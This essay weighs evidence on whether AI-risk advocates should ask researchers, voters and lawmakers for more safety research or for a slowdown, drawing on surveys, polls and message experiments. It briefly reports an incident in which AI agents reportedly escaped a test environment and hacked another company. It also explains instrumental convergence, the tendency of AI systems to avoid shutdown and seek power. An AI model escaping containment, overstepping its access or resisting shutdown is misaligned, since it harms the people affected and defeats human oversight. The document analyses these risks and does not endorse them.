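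### Tools and agents

Severin Field, who worked on those interviews, had earlier emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree so much about the danger, and got 111 responses (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. About two-thirds of respondents were academics.

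Field found that 78 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People working in industry rejected the second statement even more firmly than safety researchers did, but the groups were too small to conclude much about either. There were probably seven safety researchers, since their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, and the industry averages fit a group of 14. The results for the whole sample agree with AI Impacts' finding that few researchers object to safety work.

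According to Field, the experts fall into two clusters. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool and would like AGI sooner. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and want more caution.

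The clusters help explain why the research message has wider support. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can agree that it should be safe, and can work on making it safer, without accepting that it might resist its makers. The slowdown message is harder to accept because it usually depends on the belief that AI may become an agent nobody can control. Someone who sees AI as a tool may be baffled by the request to slow down rather than offended by it.

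The two clusters overlap more than that suggests. Field identified them from correlations between answers, some of them modest, and many respondents must have held beliefs from both. For example, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and so many said researchers should be concerned about those risks that at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to look into it. Advocates of the research message have the most to gain from people who hold both views.

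The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. A third of the sample had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain power. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21 percent, which can't be right if the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. Field concludes that advocates should begin by teaching the basic concepts.

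That is sensible advice, but the correlation doesn't show that teaching would change anyone's mind. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and including safety researchers in the sample strengthens the link between knowledge and concern. Field's result still casts some doubt on Ruthenis's view that the machine-learning researchers who care about the question have nearly all made up their minds. Some may have formed an opinion without hearing the main argument, and many may never have cared enough to look for it.

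### What researchers like to read

Advocates who want to teach those concepts have to choose which material to recommend. In March 2022, Vael Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts in structured interviews and asked for their reactions. According to Field's summary of the findings, machine-learning researchers preferred material written for people like them, which was usually by other machine-learning researchers and tended to be more technical and less philosophical.

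This preference could have several causes. A machine-learning researcher who writes about risk will probably use evidence the field respects and avoid terms that only safety advocates know. They also write as a colleague and are less likely than an outsider to accuse readers of endangering the world. Because these qualities tend to occur together, a general preference for such material doesn't establish whether readers are responding to the technical content, the tone or the author's standing.

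Byrnes's case for gentleness would be stronger if tone were the main cause. If content matters more, an advocate could still get a hearing for a slowdown by making a good technical argument, such as a careful case for pausing the largest training runs. A preference for technical material therefore doesn't imply a preference for the research message. An advocate can use the finding without knowing its cause, by asking a respected machine-learning researcher to present the argument for either message.

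### From opinions to behavior

Advocates want researchers to act, but surveys measure only what researchers say. Field's results offer a modest test of whether concern leads even to a little reading. At least three-quarters of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for that concern. At least 38 percent of respondents therefore endorsed the concern without having learned this reason for it. Researchers whose concern hasn't led them to read a short explanation are unlikely to change jobs because of it.

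Field also ran a small experiment, which comes closer than the other studies to testing a message. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings and had them rate nine statements about AI before and after reading it. One reading was an excerpt from Stuart Russell that summarizes worries about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

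In the surveys, people who know more about safety may have been more worried to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem, so if one reading changes opinions more than another, the readers' earlier interests are unlikely to be the reason. But with 111 participants, each reading had only about 28 readers, so chance could easily hide all but a large difference.

The readings differed in author, age, subject and vividness, so even a clear winner wouldn't show whether asking for a slowdown had helped or hurt. The nine statements that participants rated were about beliefs, such as whether AGI is too far away to worry about, so a participant who came to see AI as more dangerous would count as a success even if they had also decided never to speak to a safety advocate again.

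The evidence on researchers' behavior is mostly anecdotal. lc's blunt conversation with EleutherAI went better than the one Byrnes imagined, but the listeners already accepted the danger. No comparable account describes someone politely giving the slowdown message to researchers who think of AI as a tool, the group Byrnes's prediction is mainly about.

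## How the public and lawmakers respond to each message

Slowing AI development would require AI researchers to give up part of their work, but would require almost nothing of a nurse or a bus driver. Grace found strangers much easier to convince than AI professors, and polls suggest the strangers she met weren't unusual. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, slightly more preferred faster progress than slower.

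People who think AI development should be slower may not support a policy to slow it, however. Researchers also need to test two parts of a campaigner's message separately. The theme is the harm the message describes, such as extinction, unemployment or damage to children. The request is what the campaigner wants people to support, such as safety research, regulation or a pause. Campaigners can pair any theme with any request, for instance by asking for a pause because of unemployment, or for research because of extinction. Most studies of messages compare themes, but people cite the results as if they showed which request to make.

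### Polls about pace and pauses

The share of people who say AI is moving too fast varies from poll to poll. It was 71 percent in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Earlier that month, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that only half of the voters in another poll gave that answer. Opinion probably didn't move 14 points in a few weeks. Differences in question wording and in whom the pollsters interviewed must account for much of the gap, so it would be unwise to read a trend into these figures.

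Polls that describe a policy are more useful to an advocate. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults. Future of Life Institute (2025) also asked Americans about a pause. Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. Fox News offered registered voters the same choice in a poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

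| Poll | What it offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until there are stronger regulations | 67% in favor, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast, 11% unsure |
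| Balara (Fox News) | A careful approach to manage risks to the United States, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

The first two questions test a request for a pause directly, and about two-thirds of Americans support it. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, which is a reason to distrust its figure, but Verasight found nearly the same. Verasight's wording also favored a pause, though. The question opened with "Some experts have proposed", called the pause temporary, and mentioned no downside or counterargument. It also concerned systems that outperform people at most tasks, so a respondent who thinks such systems are decades away could support the pause without expecting it to affect anything they use.

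Gallup and Fox News did mention a downside to caution, which makes the large majorities they found more impressive. Even among Republicans, 79 percent favored keeping the rules in Gallup's poll. But Gallup put data security and AI safety in the same answer, so some respondents may have been thinking about data security. Neither poll asked whether people would support stopping anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A campaigner who asks for a slower pace therefore starts with more public support than one who asks for an indefinite halt, as MIRI does.

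AI Impacts asked researchers about both messages, but these polls of the public have no comparable figure for more safety research. Probably few people would object to it, but without that figure nobody can say how much public support an advocate loses by asking for a slowdown instead.

### Broad support and low priority

Lawmakers also need to know how many voters care enough to act on the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters care little about an issue, officials and interest groups decide it among themselves. They expect this to favor the technology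 industry in the United States.

Voters express much more concern about AI when pollsters ask about it alone. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent. But respondents didn't have to say whether it was more urgent than the price of groceries, and a voter can consider several problems extremely urgent but vote based on only one.

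A similar gap appears in people's views on extinction. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, in which 22 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Wilson thinks people haven't grasped the implications of what they believe. Some may instead have given an offhand answer to a strange question, and it is hard to keep worrying about a risk spread over 50 years. Either way, advocates will overestimate how many people are ready to act if they count everyone who calls extinction likely.

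Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. Labow reported that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither party could do a good job. A politician could see this as an opportunity, since no rival has claimed the issue. It also means neither party currently loses many votes by ignoring it.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

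Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which themes would make people care more and which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The resulting scores rank the messages against one another.

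Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk does not engage the public effectively and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for advocacy and communications organizations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a professional interest in how campaigns approach it.

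This kind of test would have produced a ranking whether all 18 messages had persuaded half the people who read them or nobody. The scores show that jobs are a better theme than extinction for an average American choosing between slogans, but they don't show that talking about extinction fails, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages.

The wording of a single message can also determine how a theme scores. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two as best and as worst about equally often. Three different messages about extinction might likewise have scored better or worse than the three tested.

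The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Average rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. Protest movements depend on a small number of very committed people, and a theme that bores most others may still be what recruits them. A theme can also rank high without leading people to act. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected possible job losses with politics, and they tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

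Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a weak theme: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They admit in a footnote that the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, did change public opinion. They explain that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This supports the third reason and weakens the first, since a film about nuclear war also strongly reminds viewers of death. The fairly good result for weapons of mass destruction is further evidence for this. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, advocates may be able to talk about extinction successfully once they have something familiar to compare it with.

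A later poll fits the ranking but makes extinction look less hopeless as a theme. In October 2026, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News story about a poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos. A third of adults is a large audience for any campaign, though many more saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65 percent) or hacking secure computers (73 percent).

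None of this evidence tests how people respond to a particular request. Every theme in the experiment aimed to get people to take some civic action on AI, so the result gives no reason to prefer asking for research over asking for a pause. Anyone who follows the advice also risks prompting demands that are too narrow, since parents who are angry about chatbots may ask only for age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI politically important and so create demand for broader measures. That could happen, but they measured only the first of these steps.

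### People who reject the extinction statement

In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31.2 percent who disagreed into themes. There were apparently a little over 300 of these explanations, since two people accounted for 0.6 percent of them.

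The most common reason, which 36 percent gave, was that other problems mattered more. The statement may have prompted this answer by listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several people objected to the comparison, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Many others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Respondents who talked about other priorities may still want something done about AI, because they were asked whether it belongs with threats that serious.

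Another 23.4 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. One person concluded that the danger was far off because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people saw the harmlessness of current AI as reason enough not to prepare, perhaps because they assumed there would be time to react later. Before asking these people to support either more safety research or slower development, an advocate needs to explain why preparation has to start early.

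Only 8.8 percent of the people who rejected the statement said that AI would remain under human control, and 2.9 percent dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some in the first group wrote that AI can only do what its programmers tell it to, a misunderstanding that Grace hoped to correct.

People's explanations are an imperfect guide to what would change their minds. Someone who distrusts the whole subject may name climate change because it is the first respectable reason they think of. The answers also date from 2023, when AI systems were much less capable, so the "not yet" group may have shrunk. Finally, the statement is a claim about priorities, not a policy proposal, so someone who rejects it might still accept more safety research as a modest precaution while opposing a pause.

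### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

An Oxford master's student who posted her results online as Johanna tested the effect of tone by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. A control group read no article, and each of the others read one about how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article described only the dangers, the second emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk and said whether they would support each of two policies: a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and a six-month pause on certain AI development.

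The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, it reduced the share of people who rated the existential risk extremely low to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who rated it extremely high from 2 to 9 percent. This fits poorly with the theory that people dismiss reminders of death to defend themselves. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect, but it still persuaded more people than the hopeful one.

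It also increased support for the pause the most. All three articles increased support for a regulatory agency compared with the control group, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Johanna's analysis suggests that this was partly because they had more faith that regulation would work, and that this faith mattered more than fear for supporting regulation.

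An advocate who asks for a pause might therefore do best to explain the danger, while one who asks for regulation also has to show that rules can be effective. Public skepticism makes the second task harder. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found majorities of every age group and education level doubting that government policy would do its job. A pause is easier to picture, and listeners may not need to trust an agency to imagine companies stopping work for six months. (Somebody would have to check that they had stopped, of course, but the question didn't raise this.)

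The experiment is the best available evidence on how one kind of message affects support for different requests, but it has clear limits. It randomly assigned people to articles but not to emotions, so the finding that fear drove support for a pause comes from comparing people who felt more or less afraid, and they may have differed in other ways. Each of the three tones had only one article, and one may have been better written than the others. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer for the work. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk, paid for the participants.

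The experiment also didn't vary the request. All participants read about the danger and then answered questions about both policies, so the results don't show how they would have felt about an article that demanded a pause. It is easier to agree to a pause when a researcher asks about it than when a campaigner insists on it.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short explanations of why AI might be catastrophic. The explanations were a report that experts were worried, an account of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The whole exercise took about three minutes on average.

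Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence, but the study exaggerates how easy. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, and the study had no control group. Participants judged for themselves whether the reading had changed their minds, with three answers for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned. The story scored best and the report of expert worry came second, but each explanation had only 25 readers and the differences were not statistically significant.

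Experts' warnings did worse with some audiences in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July its script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had said so. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

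In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people who had seen the future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible. Some compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Terminator*. This fits the idea that extinction is a weak theme mainly because it is unfamiliar, since hearing about a real incident made it easier for listeners to imagine something worse.

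The memo gives no participant numbers or dial scores and names no sponsor, so readers cannot check whether "sizable" is accurate. Other changes to the script may also have helped. The new version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI was making people dumber with one that AI was dehumanizing. The general mood may also have shifted because the incident was in the news between the two rounds, although most participants hadn't heard of it.

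Engagious tested requests for safeguards, not for a slowdown. The script proposed government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, an emergency off switch for AI, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centers. People supported these measures in July whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

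An advocate can apparently get support for safety rules without persuading anyone about extinction. The dial tests didn't measure whether people would also support a costly pause without being persuaded about extinction.

### An audience for the blunt version

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' survey answers from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

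The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. After the talk, the average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and only 6 lowered it. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

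These results are some evidence against the fear that a blunt message puts off people hearing the argument for the first time. But the audience was unusual, since they had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with that title and already thought extinction about as likely as not. There was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Forty people took only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the paper overstates the change. After an hour of argument, people may also feel some pressure to report a higher number, even in an anonymous survey.

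Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement started at 93 percent, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96 percent. Among the general public, 70 percent agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, while Rethink Priorities found 59 percent agreement. Different pollsters can get quite different results even with identical wording.

The survey didn't ask about a halt, which Soares's organization wants. One more question could have shown whether people who accept his account of the danger also accept his remedy.

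As with researchers, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns members of the public to either the research message or the slowdown message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a fairly similar method. Its participants answered questions, read a packet of articles, and answered again. Four of the packets varied the kind of AI system and whether the language made it sound human, and a fifth emphasized severe, large-scale risks to society. But the packets did not differ in what they asked readers to support.

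### Briefings for lawmakers

The evidence on lawmakers comes mostly from advocates who briefed them. Orpheus16, one of the people who had proposed the ways of delaying AGI that Shah criticized, had roughly 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Orpheus16 later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the meetings were more encouraging than many people in AI safety would have expected. But the subject was getting attention around the time of Altman's Senate hearing, and listening politely to advocates is a large part of a staffer's job. A visitor's account can show that offices were willing to hear about catastrophic risk, but not whether they treated it differently from other issues they heard about that week.

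ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has briefed British politicians on a larger scale. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. By that December, over 100 had publicly supported the group's campaign. Their support doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is a better measure than an impression of how a meeting went, because a politician who signs something may have to defend it later.

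The statement the lawmakers supported refers to the risk of extinction and warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but its request is moderate. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, while ControlAI itself wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. ControlAI's success suggests that advocates can talk to lawmakers about extinction without losing their support, although many campaigners assume the opposite. It is much weaker evidence about how those lawmakers would respond if asked to support a pause.

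In both cases the advocates chose which politicians to approach and met only those who agreed. Politicians who already worried about AI were presumably more likely to accept. Nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a briefing that asked only for safety research, so there is nothing to compare the results with. Some who signed might also have done so without a briefing, as AI became more prominent.

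Public opinion has had limited influence on the American government so far. In October 2026, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society. By then, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reported. He had also met technology leaders at the White House that September, and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Politicians can leave it at self-policing as long as the voters who want AI to slow down care more about other issues.

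## Whether accepting the problem leads people to support a slowdown

An advocate who asks only for more safety research may still hope for a slowdown, because people who learn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how to prevent it, might conclude on their own that companies should slow down. MIRI's strategy assumes they won't. MIRI has said that probably its most important reason for being blunt is that it wants very large political measures and thinks only the complete message will move people to act on them.

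### The steps from one message to the other

Written out in full, the argument for a slowdown has five steps:

1. AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody has worked out how to prevent it.
3. Nobody will work it out in time if development continues at its present pace.
4. Slowing development is possible.
5. Slowing it would help.

People need to accept only that the risk is serious and unsolved to support more safety research. Whether they also support a slowdown depends on their views about how fast research will go, what companies and governments can agree on, and what a delay would lead to. A researcher who has thought hard about alignment may have no opinion on any of these.

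Many people doubt that time is short. One commenter on Grace's essay recalled that President Obama, near the end of his time in office, asked scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger from AI. According to the commenter, the conclusion was that the government needn't pay attention because the threat was not immediate. A government that believes this can fund safety research without slowing AI development. Asking for more research may even encourage the belief, since the more money and talent a problem attracts, the easier it is to assume that someone is handling it.

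Someone can also accept that superintelligence would be deadly and still never see a reason to stop any particular model. Another commenter asked whether anyone should build an AI that is 1 percent better than the current best. Usually the answer is yes, because the result is prettier artwork or better predictions of protein shapes, and nobody dies. If developers keep giving that answer, they may eventually build something that kills everyone, but nobody knows how many improvements that would take. Even if 99 out of 100 laboratories decide to stop, the last one can go ahead unless something restrains it.

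Grace devoted much of her essay to whether slowing AI is possible. She thinks that people who call technology unstoppable overestimate the economic forces behind it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows how long a valuable invention can go undeveloped when few people see its value, but many people already see the value of AI.

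A commenter offered a more useful comparison, between technologies that campaigners managed to hinder, such as genetically modified crops, and fossil fuels, which they mostly haven't. The whole economy already ran on fossil fuels, so replacing them is slow and expensive. Modified crops were new, and governments could restrict them at little immediate cost. If this is right, slowing AI gets harder as more businesses come to depend on it, and someone who takes ten years to accept that a slowdown is possible may by then be wrong. (A pause on new training runs would leave existing models in use, however, so it might stay closer to nuclear power, where societies kept their existing plants but built far fewer new ones.)

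Other people accept the rest of the argument but doubt that slowing down would help. Matuschak's *Slow down AI* lists several reasons why it might not. The continued progress in chips and algorithms that worried Shah would make it easier for anyone who broke the rules to train a dangerous model, and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if a pause ended. Stopping later might also be better, because alignment research may be more productive on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Matuschak notes, as some evidence against this last point, that much of the progress in understanding what happens inside AI models has come from very small models.

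The worry about a sudden jump is known as the overhang argument. A participant in the forum thread *yams's Shortform* quotes the reply that this argument gives a second-order effect of a pause more weight than its first-order effect. A pause mainly delays dangerous systems, and the jump afterward would have to be large enough to cancel the delay. This could happen, depending on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. One commenter on Grace's essay guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would look for better algorithms instead of buying more chips. An advocate therefore has to defend a particular slowdown, and a listener who likes the general idea may reject every specific proposal.

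Some people worry that AI could turn against humanity, but think it more likely that China's government will use AI to establish a permanent dictatorship if democracies hold back. One commenter cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as someone who argues along these lines in public. People with this view can want much more safety research and still want their own country to go faster.

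The five steps make it look unlikely that accepting the problem will lead people to support a slowdown, but some people come to support one in other ways. One of Grace's readers thought society would by default adopt regulation that slows AI. Most people aren't excited about a technology that would upend their lives, and the reader expected them to demand rules once they thought it was close. The polls on the pace of AI fit this well, since most Americans already thought it was moving too fast without having heard an argument about alignment.

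Disapproval can also spread without much argument. A reviewer of Grace's post, writing a year later, recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2021 that it would help if people found work on dangerous technology embarrassing, and recalled him answering that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer had come to disagree, because genetically engineering humans is embarrassing in our culture but could easily have been exciting in another. AI researchers mostly enjoy their field and have careers in it, so their attitudes would have to change more, and the gaps in the argument probably matter most for them.

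### An example with invented numbers

The research message wins more support for a slowdown than the slowdown message only if enough of the people it persuades go on to support one. The share required depends on how many people the slowdown message would have persuaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate can give either message to 100 people who don't yet support a slowdown. The research message persuades 70 of them that the problem is serious and needs more work, while the slowdown message persuades 25 to support a slowdown. If *f* is the share of those 70 who later support a slowdown, the research message produces 70 × *f* supporters, which is more than 25 only if *f* is above 25/70, or about 36 percent.

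Byrnes feared that the slowdown message would alienate people. If it alienates 20, and each counts as half a lost supporter, its net gain falls from 25 to 15. The follow-through that the research message needs to match it then falls to 15/70, or about 21 percent.

People who accept the research message still have three steps to take before they support a slowdown. For 36 percent of them to get there, an average of about 71 percent of those who reach each step must accept it. For 21 percent, the average is about 60 percent. Neither average is absurd, but a single unpopular step could greatly reduce the total. If only 30 percent believe that slowing is possible, no more than 30 percent can end up supporting a slowdown, however many accept the other steps.

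The 36 percent threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The 25 people who would agree to a slowdown if asked are presumably among the 70 who would agree that the problem is serious. If all 25 came to support a slowdown without being asked, follow-through would be 25/70, and the two messages would produce equal support. The research message does better only if it also leads to support from people who would have refused a direct request. Someone who resents a demand today might come to support a slowdown on their own next year. But the advocate is also relying on the 25 to do so unprompted, and some of them may never think about it.

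Support for a slowdown is also useless if it comes after somebody has built the dangerous system. Suppose that each year, 10 percent of those who accept the problem but don't yet support a slowdown come to support one. Follow-through then passes 21 percent in the third year and 36 percent in the fifth. An advocate who expects superintelligence in 20 years can wait that long. But by the end of three years, the research message would have produced only about 19 supporters of a slowdown, so an advocate who expects superintelligence by then should prefer the research message only if the slowdown message would alienate more than about 12 people.

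Nobody has measured the real rate. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found twice as much support for more safety research as for slower progress. Based on its published totals, the share of those wanting more research who also wanted slower progress could be anywhere from about 7 to 50 percent, a range that includes both thresholds. A more exact figure would still only describe opinions at one moment, while an advocate needs to know whether accepting the problem changes people's views on pace over the following years.

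Instead of relying on people who accept the problem to support a slowdown on their own, an advocate can ask for research first and return later to ask for a slowdown. The second request would then go to people who already accept the danger, and even Byrnes thought directness might work with them. It may be awkward if a listener wonders whether the first conversation was only a way to set up the second, and the plan fails if the advocate keeps putting the second one off.

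The example leaves out the value of the safety research. An advocate who thinks research is likely to solve the problem might reasonably choose the research message even if it led no one to support a slowdown.

### People who decided to build it first

The example also assumes that people who accept the danger but don't support a slowdown do no harm, yet some of the most influential people to take the danger seriously started AI companies.

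On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. A commenter there pointed out that both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had met him at least once in 2015.

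Altman had considered a halt to AI development and rejected it as impossible. The danger then became a reason to build AI, because the remaining question was who would build it. To change his mind, an advocate would have had to persuade him that people could stop AI development, rather than give him more evidence that AI was dangerous.

The founders were concerned about more than safety. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk was afraid of DeepMind winning and that, according to two of his co-founders, he worried its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". One of those co-founders, Greg Brockman, had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". The founders had wanted to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, but within two years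 they were suspicious of one another. In a 2017 email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they also questioned Altman's motives.

Warnings about AI may have sped up its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduces the tweet, interprets it as a retort to Yudkowsky's accusations, so Altman may have been exaggerating to annoy him. But Alton's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's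 founders to their first funder.

That funder's interest in AI may not have come from a warning. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces Yudkowsky's influence on the investor Peter Thiel and on a co-founder of DeepMind, but notes that Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring superintelligence about sooner. Some of his influence may date from that period. Altman's tweet also credits him with making people interested in AGI, not with making them afraid of it. To explain why superintelligence is dangerous, a speaker has to explain how powerful it would be, and an ambitious listener may remember the power better than the danger.

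The founding of Anthropic, a frontier developer, repeated the pattern. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes the founders as "safety-forward ex-OpenAI staff", and the company soon worked with biosecurity experts to find out how much a language model could help a would-be bioterrorist. Anthropic's current argument against pausing unilaterally is a version of Altman's. In 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace but still opposed a pause. If that counts as coming to support a slowdown, he did so about five years after he helped found the company.

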